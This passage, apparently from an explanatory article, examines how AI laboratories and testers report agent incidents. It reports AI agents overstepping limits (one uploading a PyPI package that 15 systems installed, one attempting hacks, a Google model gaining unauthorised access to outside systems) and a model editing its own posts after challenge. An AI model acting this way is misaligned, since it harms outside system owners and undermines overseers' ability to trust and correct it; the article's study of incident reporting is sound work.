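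The ROME case shows the risk of settling on misconfiguration as the explanation too early. Alibaba's team at first suspected a misconfiguration, and if they had only tightened the firewall, the agent's behaviour would have remained unchanged.

### What laboratories choose to publish

These reports cover only a selection of incidents, so they can mislead even when each one is accurate. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that no model in its four incidents had tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. The assessment stated that it excluded AISI's case, in which Mythos 5, the same model that had uploaded the PyPI package, edited its own posts after someone challenged them. A reader who knew only about Anthropic's incidents would have underestimated the model.

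Outside testers correct for some of this, but they need access to the models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a later model from the institute that had found the problem. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing unintended behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. That would be an improvement, although Anthropic would still apply the criteria itself.

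Outsiders occasionally find traces of incidents without help from a laboratory. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September report by the research group Transluce, which found agent activity, including attempted hacks, on urlquery.net, a public service for checking suspicious web addresses. Their reference list also includes three incident notices and nine misalignment reports from OpenAI, and an NBC News story about a Google model that gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The list could be a starting point for an overview of the summer's incidents, but nobody is obliged to keep it up to date.

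The reports are also hard to combine. Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, AISI counts one incident with 19 actions in ten runs, and OpenAI publishes notices and reports. AISI also redacts the name of the project that Mythos 5 attacked. This protects the maintainer but prevents anyone from linking the case to a security record about the project. A common form such as FLARE-AI could reduce the problem if laboratories used it for their own findings.

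Many companies use software that automatically checks their installed packages against vulnerability databases. A package that an agent uploaded during a test can do as much damage as one uploaded by a criminal, but a laboratory's post about it does not feed into those checks. The owners of the 15 systems that installed the PyPI package therefore depended on Anthropic to identify and contact them.
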